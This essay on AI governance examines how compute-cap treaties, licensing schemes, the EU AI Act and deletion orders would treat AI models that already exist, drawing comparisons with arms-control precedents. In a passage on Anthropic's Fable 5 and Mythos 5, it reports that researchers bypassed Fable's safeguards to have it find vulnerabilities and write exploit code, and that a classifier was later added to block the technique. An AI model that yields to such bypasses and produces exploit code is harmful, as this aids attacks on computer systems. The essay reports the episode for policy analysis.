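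The models of 2026 make it even harder to assume that running existing models does little to speed up the creation of more advanced AI. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which means an effect like giving each of its researchers a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Full automation falls under a higher level, "Critical". Anyone who accepts the test result and shares MIRI's concerns should want some control over how a company uses such a model for its own research.

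A government could still defend exempting 2026 models, because the November warning from Britain's AI Security Institute was about future systems. But it would be less confident about those models than the MIRI researchers were about 2025 models.

An agreement would exempt the models that exist when it takes effect. In November 2025, MIRI imagined that its agreement would take effect in one to two years, so the exemption would cover the models of late 2026 or 2027. MIRI acknowledged that AI might be able to do frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years. On that schedule, the exemption could cover the kind of model that MIRI wanted the agreement to prevent.

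The draft does not provide for safety tests of the exempt models. Its technical body can require evaluations only of models produced by declared training or post-training. If an owner did not change Heron's weights, the body would have no explicit power to test it. The same would apply to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If the agreement had begun in October 2026, OpenAI could have run Astra and sold access to it without any evaluation under the agreement.

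MIRI has kept its thresholds despite these developments. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24. MIRI's May 2026 overview repeats them. The main change was to the approval of medium-sized runs. The earlier version let a developer go ahead if the international agency did not reply within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. The November draft requires written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors.

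The conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues, published in July 2026, still describes the proposal as technically sufficient "if implemented today", though they may have written this earlier. They add that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

Two changes would make the exemption less dependent on the assumption. Drafters could set a fixed date, such as 31 August 2025, and exempt only older models, which people have now used for more than a year. Or they could exempt newer models only after testing them for specific abilities, such as doing AI research without human help. The fixed date is simpler, but it would take away newer services that people have come to rely on. Tests would save more of these services, but regulators would have to trust evaluations that MIRI itself considers unreliable, partly because testers often fail to bring out everything a model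 can do.

### Caps above and below the best existing models

Drafters don't need to exempt existing models from a cap that none of them exceeds. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, proposes such a cap in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and running a model faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak output of about 50,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. This was among the largest training runs of that year, so Aguirre's training limit would have required no exemptions in 2025.

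This may have changed. Epoch AI has found that the computation used for the largest models grows four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, developers would go from 5×10^26 to 10^27 in about six months and reach roughly 2×10^27 within a year. They rarely publish these figures, so outsiders cannot be sure whether any 2026 model exceeds the cap. If one does, Aguirre's rule would now need an exemption, though it needed none when he wrote it. His limit on running speed would also apply to old models, but it would constrain only the very largest services.

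Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for AI, a system of controls with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had already passed that level in 2025. The controls mainly target chip access and future training runs, so the status of those models is unclear.

The central provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023, bans the development of AI systems above a threshold that the parties would agree on. The other main provisions cover emergency plans, an international agency and protection for whistleblowers. These provisions also leave open whether an owner may keep running or retraining a model that is already above the threshold. Miotti's later work with the campaign group ControlAI relies more on licences.

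| Blueprint | Training cap (FLOP) | Models above the cap in 2025 | Treatment of those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 50 to 100 | Owners may run them, with post-training runs of up to 10^23 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | About 30 | Unclear |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | None known | Limit on running speed |
| Miotti and Wasil | For the parties to agree | Depends on the cap | Unclear |

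If a treaty bans only development, its parties will probably let existing models run, since running a model is not developing it. Whether they would also allow further training depends on how they define "development". One government could count reinforcement learning on an old base model as development, while another could count it as maintenance. Scher and colleagues avoid this dispute by defining all such training as post-training and setting a numerical threshold for it.

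MIRI set its cap below the frontier as a precaution because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. It regards even 10^24 as a gamble. It hopes that the unacceptable level of ability lies above that of the best existing models but does not know how far above. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a future training run could produce a far more capable model than past runs of the same size did. The fact that runs hundreds of times larger than MIRI's cap have not caused a catastrophe therefore does not show that a much higher cap would be safe.

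There is a safety reason for letting Heron run while competitors may not train even a weaker model. Millions of people may have used Heron for a year, so regulators have some evidence of how it behaves, while nobody has used a competitor's new model. But this reason supports exempting only models with a long public record, not a model that a company finished last week or has used only internally.

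The difference between old and new models may also disappear quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI in December 2025, analyzes how fast the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. If Heron was a year old when the agreement began, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match a year-old model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP at the usual rate of threefold per year, which is still far short of Heron. At 60-fold per year, it would match one trained with 6×10^25 FLOP and slightly surpass Heron.

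Heron's exemption would then be worth little, but the cap would also fail to achieve MIRI's aim of keeping new models below the old frontier. The 60-fold rate is only MIRI's suggestion and may not last, so a negotiator could not rely on either outcome.

### The case for and against run-only permits

A strict run-only permit, which forbids all further training, is easier to check than the rules in the MIRI draft because inspectors need only establish that no training takes place. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can help enforce the ban. If owners are allowed to do some post-training, inspectors have to measure how much, and owners need at least some fast connections.

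This simple rule leaves defects in the model, although the company can still filter the model's answers. The MIRI allowance mostly solves this problem, because a typical repair uses less than 10^22 FLOP and needs no approval. A larger repair would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. An American company might then have to show its training data to inspectors from its main competitor's country, and might prefer not to fix the defect.

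Allowing small repairs without approval would help safety more than it would help an owner build a much better model, provided that the agreement also limits the total computation used for them. A regulator could allow each closed model 10^22 FLOP a year and require approval for anything beyond that. The owner in the example above could then retrain on about a billion tokens a year, but would need 15 years to match the computation used in R1's final training stage.

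Limits on training do not restrict how much computation an owner spends running a model. Many current models give better answers when they work on a question for longer, which uses more computation but does not change the weights. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that this trend could undermine rules based on training computation. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses the same trend in relation to MIRI's three thresholds. The owner of an exempt model could therefore make it more useful by buying chips, and software around the model can improve it further. Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses this directly, but would need to be much lower to affect most services.

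The need for more inference also makes downloaded weights somewhat less of a concern. If a model reaches its best performance only with thousands of chips, a person with 16 H100s cannot match that performance by downloading the weights. Exempting open models would then be less risky, and the companies with the largest clusters would gain most from an exemption for closed models.

A run-only permit weakens the reward for racing but does not remove it, because Heron could earn large profits even if it never changed, provided the cap lasts for many years and competitors cannot catch up. A permit that expires after two or three years unless a regulator renews it would reduce this advantage. It would also give the regulator a regular occasion to check whether the model is still safe to run, which the MIRI draft never requires.

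## Licensing models after they have been trained

A regulator can require a licence for a model that is already running, which would add the safety check that the MIRI draft leaves out. But most licensing schemes assume that a developer submits a plan, waits for approval and then trains. Heron has already been trained, so the regulator has to decide which conditions still make sense and what to do about the rest.

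### Conditions an owner can still meet

Testing poses the fewest problems, because evaluators mostly work on finished models anyway. They can check whether Heron helps with cyberattacks or carries out AI research as easily in its second year as on its first day. Good tests for dangerous abilities often include some fine-tuning, which shows what the model could do if somebody removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A run-only permit would therefore need an exception for testers.

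The owner can also tighten the security of the weights and start reporting incidents, but neither step fixes earlier failures. If a thief copied Heron's weights last spring, better security now does not recover the copy, and the owner may have deleted the logs of earlier incidents. A security condition is pointless for an open model such as DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can already download the weights.

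A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An owner can write one for an old model if the argument rests on tests or on the safeguards around the model. Some arguments rest instead on how the model was trained. A developer might claim that Heron knows little about dangerous viruses because engineers removed papers about them from the training data. Without records of the filtering, the regulator cannot check that the papers were removed and has to rely on tests.

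A regulator cannot usefully approve a training plan after the model has been trained, because the point of approval is to let the regulator change or refuse a run before it produces anything. An owner also cannot hand over data records that it never kept. Its engineers could download the same web pages again, but many pages will have changed, and nobody could prove which ones the model was trained on.

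| Licence condition | Can the owner of a trained model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of abilities | Yes |
| Safety case | Yes, if it relies on tests and safeguards; less well if it relies on training records |
| Security of weights | From now on, and only for weights that nobody else holds |
| Incident reporting | From now on, and for the past if logs survive |
| Approval of the training plan | No |
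| Records of training data | Only if the developer kept them |

If a regulator requires training records that a developer did not keep, it effectively bans the model. Waiving the requirement, however, would favour careless developers over careful ones, who kept their records and now have to answer questions about them. It would be fairer to accept a small burden on the owner in place of the missing records, such as extra testing or a shorter licence.

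American drug regulation offers a precedent for licensing products already on sale. A 1962 law required drug makers to show that their products were effective as well as safe, and it covered drugs that the government had approved since 1938. Makers had two years to gather evidence. In 1966, regulators began reviewing more than 3,000 products with the help of the National Academy of Sciences, and they found about three in ten ineffective. The review ran into the 1980s. It was still useful despite the delay because the drugs had not changed, but an AI model would be long out of date before such a review ended.

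### ControlAI's three licences

The campaign group ControlAI has one of the more detailed licensing schemes. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, national AI safety institutes become independent regulators and issue three kinds of licence:

- A developer needs a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It has to submit a plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting the system down.
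- Cloud companies and data centres need a compute licence if they operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, the peak output of about 50 H100s. They have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- Developers who build on a licensed model need an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically unless the application makes the model significantly more capable.

The proposal has no clause on models, such as Heron, that passed 10^25 FLOP before the scheme began. Read literally, the training licence applies to developers who aim to train a model, so Heron's owner would not need one.

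This creates a problem for everyone who builds on Heron, because the application licence assumes a licensed model. Suppose a software company has used Heron to build a tool for hospitals. If the company needs no licence, some of the most capable models in the world get the least supervision. If it needs one and cannot get it, the hospitals lose the tool even though nobody has found anything wrong with Heron. Drafters could solve this with a sentence that treats existing models as provisionally licensed until the regulator has assessed them.

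The compute licence is easier to apply to existing data centres, since it governs what they do from now on. The owner of an old data centre can track its chips and check its customers just as well as the owner of a new one.

ControlAI would also ban certain abilities and behaviour in models of any size, including Heron. Every deployed system would need a safety case, so Heron would need one to keep running, with or without a licence. AI systems would be banned from improving other AI systems, and OpenAI would probably be breaking that ban from the first day, given how it uses GPT-6.2 Astra internally. The regulator could respond to breaches by deleting the system and prosecuting the developer. With no transition period, the scheme could be much harsher on existing models than the MIRI draft, although ControlAI may not have intended this.

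### The EU's transition rule

The EU's AI Act is the first binding law that had to settle the status of existing general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Providers don't need a licence to release a model, but the Act imposes duties much like licence conditions. They must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as ControlAI's. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights.

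Under Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models had to comply immediately. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published a month before the cut-off, called this sensible because compliance takes so much time and effort. The firm also noted that the Act did not specify how it treats an old model that somebody modifies after the cut-off.

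Two extra years do not help a provider that has lost its records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the cut-off, address this problem. Providers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn anything if they cannot do so for actions already taken. They may also leave gaps in their account of the training data if the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but their copyright policy and public summary must disclose and justify each gap.

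These excuses cover the conditions that an owner cannot meet after training. They do not exempt anyone from testing an old model, securing it or reporting incidents. Their weakness is that the provider first judges what is disproportionately hard, and a company that threw its records away benefits from having done so. Disclosure at least lets competitors, authors and courts see what is missing. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could still read the Act more strictly.

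The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. This changes little for older models, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. The extra time applies to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but not to GPT-5.

The extra time may in practice exempt many models entirely. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after its release. If other models are retired as quickly, most of those released before the cut-off will be off the market or have few users by August 2027. The duties will matter mainly for old models that businesses have built into their products and cannot easily replace.

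The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it appears not to have changed the 2027 date for older general-purpose models. It also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider built both the system and the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore oversee both Heron and the chatbot that runs on it.

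The Omnibus added a transition rule for existing services. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Four extra months is much less than two years, but a provider can add a marking step to an existing service without touching old training records.

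### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the American government required a licence for two models that were already in use. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems.

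Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it disabled both models for everyone.

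The letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Officials call this notice an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), they have used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China, but had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

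On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos again, but Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

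Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several changes and promises the company had made in the meantime. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. An owner can do all of these things after training, and none required Anthropic to justify how it had trained the model.

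The government did not restrict older models. Anthropic tested eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all could produce the same exploit code as Fable. Judging by the evidence in the Amazon report, Commerce had restricted a three-day-old model for something older models could also do. But Anthropic ran the test itself and covered only one technique. It also describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so officials could reasonably have worried about what a broader bypass of Fable would release.

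### Whether this was licensing

Many commentators have described the US government's control over frontier model releases as a form of licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it an arbitrary licensing regime that acts only after release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) explains how a voluntary scheme can become mandatory in practice. The government keeps its test for which models are covered secret, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part.

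Lutnick's words support this reading. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes him as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

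The June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models, but the disclaimer covers only the section it appears in, so it does not stop Commerce from using an older law. The legal requirement formally concerned exports. Anthropic never obtained a licence to run Fable, and Americans never needed one to use it. Lutnick withdrew the requirement once the company had made its promises.

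A less charitable explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the defence secretary celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials' concern went beyond one company, though it does not rule out a wish to punish Anthropic.

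The episode was closer to an emergency recall than to licensing, because Anthropic had no published conditions to meet, no application to file and no decision it could challenge. One lesson for grandfathering is that a government can have a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours if the developer obeys, and can then negotiate most of the conditions a licence would contain.

### Legal objections to licensing what already exists

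The legal arguments from June, beginning with fair notice, apply to any retroactive licence. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer in a lawsuit against the government. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans ask whether Commerce skipped a public notice that the 2018 act requires, and what a developer would have to do to get the controls lifted.

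In the government's defence, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Kessler added that "is informed" letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. These arguments may excuse haste in an emergency, but not in a planned regime, where a legislature can publish the conditions a year ahead and give owners time to meet them, as the EU did.

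Commerce may also have exceeded its legal authority. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a question to Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model by training another model on its answers. But the export regulations exempt compiled programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though people can partly reconstruct source code from those programs. The obvious remedy is a statute that explicitly covers access to hosted models.

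Owners and customers may also claim a vested right, one that a later law cannot take away. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use the model (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The suit ended without a ruling on that claim after access returned.

Such a claim would probably fail against a proper statute. A contract with Anthropic binds Anthropic and does not stop Congress from regulating the product. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make mine operators pay benefits to sick miners who had left their jobs before the law existed, even though this upset the operators' expectations. A licence for Heron would burden its owner less, since it would govern only the owner's future conduct. The claim is stronger if the state destroys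 the model or forbids all use of it, which also raises the separate question of compensation.

Due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away, gives owners better protection. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lets Commerce bring back the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, whose exact terms are secret. Spencer Fane objects that the company would have no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from most of the court review that government agencies ordinarily face.

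In an emergency, courts let governments act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court accepted that a city could seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Suspending a hosted model is easier to justify, because the regulator can restore it undamaged after a few weeks. The suspension should expire unless the regulator proves its case at a prompt hearing.

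A licence could even improve the owner's position. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state generally cannot take away a driver's licence without a hearing, because people come to depend on it. Once Heron had a licence, its owner could probably claim similar protection. Licensing dozens of old models without testing them would therefore be dangerous, because the regulator would find each licence harder to withdraw.

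The free-speech objection is the least settled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in August, argues that lower courts still disagree about when the First Amendment protects code. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because nobody can read them to learn an idea. A model's answers look much more like speech, and users have an interest in receiving them.

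The government can reply that it restricts what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, regardless of the opinions it expresses. That reply works only if the licensing law limits officials to such grounds. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system because it did not guarantee a quick court decision. An official who could refuse Heron a licence for any reason could also demand changes to its answers on politics, which the Center for American Progress fears could happen under the present system. Fixed tests for dangerous abilities and a short deadline for court review would remove most of that power.

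## Withdrawing or destroying existing models and chips

A regulator that refuses Heron a licence needs a way to take the model out of use. Switching off a hosted service is quick, as the American government showed with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic kept the weights and restored Fable within three weeks. Decommissioning goes further by removing the owner's ability to restore the model.

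### The steps for a service, a file and a chip

To decommission Heron, the company first closes the service and gives the regulator a list of where every copy of the weights is stored. The list would cover each data centre that runs the model, the backups, the checkpoints saved during training, compressed versions and the copies held by cloud companies that resell access. Engineers then delete the files and overwrite the storage, because ordinary deletion only marks the space as free and leaves the data there until something replaces it. The regulator also has to decide whether the order covers the training data, the code and any smaller models trained on Heron's outputs. If the company kept the data and code, it could retrain Heron on its cluster.

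There is no list of everyone who has a copy of an open model. The publisher can close its download page and ask other websites to do the same, but withdrawing the model fully would also require everyone who has downloaded the file to delete it.

Confirming that a chip has been destroyed is much simpler than confirming that a model has been. An inspector compares the chip's serial number with a register, watches a machine shred the processor and its memory, and signs a certificate.

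| | Who must act | What they destroy | What an inspector can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer and its cloud partners | Every copy of the weights, plus data and code if the order covers them | That the copies on the list are gone |
| Open model | Everyone who has downloaded it | An unknown number of copies | That the main download pages are closed |
| Chip | The owner | The processor and its memory | That this chip no longer exists |

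### Why nobody can prove that a file is gone

Inspectors can establish that a particular storage device no longer holds Heron by filling it with random data and then reading all of it back. If the device returns everything correctly and has no hidden capacity, it has no room left for the weights. If the company deposited a cryptographic fingerprint earlier, inspectors can also check before deletion that the file is Heron and not a decoy.

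These tests work only on devices that inspectors know about. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works just as well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up one terabyte and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. An employee could have made a copy months before the order, with or without the company's knowledge.

Inspectors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as access logs, network records, interviews and tips from whistleblowers, who can be offered rewards. A log can show that somebody copied the file, but a log with no sign of copying proves little if the owner could have edited it. The evidence is much better if monitoring begins before the owner has any reason to hide a copy, so a regulator that might later want Heron deleted should require the company early on to keep the weights on a few machines with slow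 outgoing connections.

A hidden copy is also of little use without chips. Inspectors who monitor large data centres would probably notice a secret service with millions of users, but they would be less likely to notice small-scale use. Thirteen H100s can hold a trillion weights in memory at one byte each, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored.

### Weights that anyone can download

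The problem is worse for openly released weights because the publisher intended them to be copied. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it, and OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss-120B. Thousands of people have since built their own versions. These have different fingerprints from the original, so a search for the original file would miss them.

Even a limited release can become irreversible. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the file was already circulating on networks that no single company controls.

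The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that proposed licensing for frontier AI, planned to exempt existing open models for this reason. One of its staff agreed with critics in 2023 that withdrawing released models was intractable. The group wanted to stop new open models from going beyond what people could already download.

A government could still ban companies from hosting or selling a particular open model. Most companies would obey, and fewer careless users would come across the model. But people who wanted it for an attack would keep their copies, so the ban would mostly affect law-abiding users. A ban therefore makes much more sense when a model causes harm through everyday use than when the concern is a few determined criminals.

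Exempting open models because nobody can recall them also gives developers an incentive to publish weights to avoid withdrawal. If Heron's owner expects the regulator to withdraw closed models but tolerate open ones, it can publish Heron's weights just before the deadline. It would lose exclusive control of the model but could still sell services built on it. To prevent this, a regime could exempt only open models released before the regime was first publicly announced, and penalise developers who publish a covered model afterwards. This would not recover the published weights, but the developer would no longer profit from releasing them.

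### Deletion orders from the US Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to destroy models. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that profiled voters with data taken from Facebook users. In 2019 the FTC ordered the company, which had already collapsed, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them.

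Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos, was the better test. The company had kept the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts, and it used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement of January 2021 gave Everalbum 90 days to delete all "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm developed even partly with the illegally collected data.

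In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had done so. Mintz concludes that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the evidence is the company's own statement. The FTC can punish a company that lies to it, and a former employee might expose the lie, but these deterrents are much weaker than having an inspector present. Paravision also had little reason to cheat, since it said its newest face-recognition model did not use the photos.

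Mintz counts three more settlements with such terms by January 2024. A December 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its face-recognition system and the algorithms built on them, and to tell other companies that held copies to do the same.

These orders depend on how companies obtained their data, so they would not help a regulator that considered a lawfully trained model too dangerous. Their wording is still useful to drafters because it covers anything developed "in whole or in part" from the forbidden material. A similar order against the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra could extend to every later model OpenAI built from the same base. Without such wording, a developer could delete a model and keep its nearly identical successor.

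The FTC may be losing interest in deletion as a remedy. In spring 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. In December 2025 the commission set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing company, partly because it considered the order too burdensome, according to Krawiec's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The Rytr order did not concern deletion, but the decision fits a softer approach to AI companies.

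### The battleships of 1922

Arms control offers examples of destruction on a far larger scale. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists 70 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that the five powers could keep, with 18 for the United States, 22 for the British Empire and 10 for each of the others. The Americans, British and Japanese had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those under construction. *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a set of slides by the naval wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy, puts the total to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons. That would exceed the roughly 1.4 million tons those three navies kept.

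Separate tables named the ships to be scrapped, but the list of ships to be kept mattered more, because any capital ship missing from it was forbidden. A licensing regime could list exempt models in the same way, by name and fingerprint. Inspectors who later found an unlisted model above the cap would not need to prove when it was trained.

The treaty required owners to scrap ships in two stages. Within six months of its taking effect, they had to remove a ship's guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and other essential equipment. Within eighteen months, they had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. Each navy could keep one capital ship at a time as a target, much as a regulator might keep one copy of a withdrawn model for safety research. The treaty provided for no inspections, but they were hardly necessary because a battleship is some 200 metres long and foreign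 observers could see whether it still had its guns.

The hardest case was Japan's battleship *Mutsu*. The original American proposal would have left each of the three largest navies with one battleship of the newest generation. But the *Mutsu* had entered service a few weeks before the talks, and donations from schoolchildren had paid for much of it, according to Naval Gazing (2018). Japan refused to scrap it, so the negotiators let the United States complete another two modern battleships and scrap two older ones, while Britain could build two new ships and scrap four. Exempting one popular new ship led to four powerful new ships elsewhere. A state that had just finished a model like Heron would probably make the same argument, and its rivals would want something in return.

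Negotiators also let each power turn two of the condemned ships into aircraft carriers, partly to save money. Carriers proved more important than battleships in the Second World War. Drafters who let owners convert training clusters to other work could likewise misjudge which uses will matter most.

### Chemical weapons and what Syria hid

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stricter checks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces it, requires each new member to declare its weapons within 30 days and submit a plan for destroying them. Inspectors count the stocks and stay at the destruction plant until the work ends, where they use cameras and have access to records. The state then certifies that it has destroyed everything it declared, and the OPCW confirms this.

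Speed is one advantage of destroying model weights over destroying chemical weapons. Engineers could delete Heron's weights in a day, whereas burning nerve agent safely is slow. Destroying the world's declared chemical weapons took 26 years. Eight states had declared them, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by 7 July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). The United States finished last, in 2023, after promising to finish by 2007 and then by 2012, as Common Dreams' *Years Behind Schedule, US Destroys Last Chemical Weapons Stockpile* reports.

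Syria exposed the main weakness of the system. It joined in 2013 and declared 26 sites. In January 2016, after about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons had been removed, the OPCW announced that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. In spring 2017, jets dropped sarin on two Syrian towns.

Inspectors could search freely only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that more than 100 additional sites may be linked to the programme, and that inspectors have visited over 20 sites since March 2025. Syrian authorities reported finding 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions (Karabacak and Demir, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, 2026). By September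 2026 Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

The OPCW's 2016 statement was accurate because it covered only what Syria had declared. Hidden copies of model weights would cause the same problem in a worse form. Chemical bombs take up space, leave residues that laboratories can detect, and need trained crews and aircraft, whereas a government could hide a banned model on a drive that fits in a drawer.

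### What weights share with warships

Frontier models resemble battleships in some ways. There are few of them, each has a name and a known owner, and building one is so expensive that other states usually know who can do it. This makes it easy to list which models are exempt and which are banned. Models also differ from battleships in ways that matter when someone has to verify that a banned model no longer exists.

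| Feature | Battleship | Closed weights | Open weights | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner copy it cheaply? | No | Yes | Yes, and so can everyone else | No |
| Can outsiders see it? | Yes | No | Yes, but not every copy | Large clusters yes, small ones often not |
| How long does replacement take? | Years | Weeks, if data, code and cluster remain | No need, since copies survive | Weeks from a working factory, years without one |
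| Who usually owns it? | A state | A company | Anyone | A company |

If a licensing regime requires verifiable destruction, chips are a better target than model weights because, like warships, they are physical objects. Whether the regime should destroy chips at all is a separate question.

### Keeping the chips

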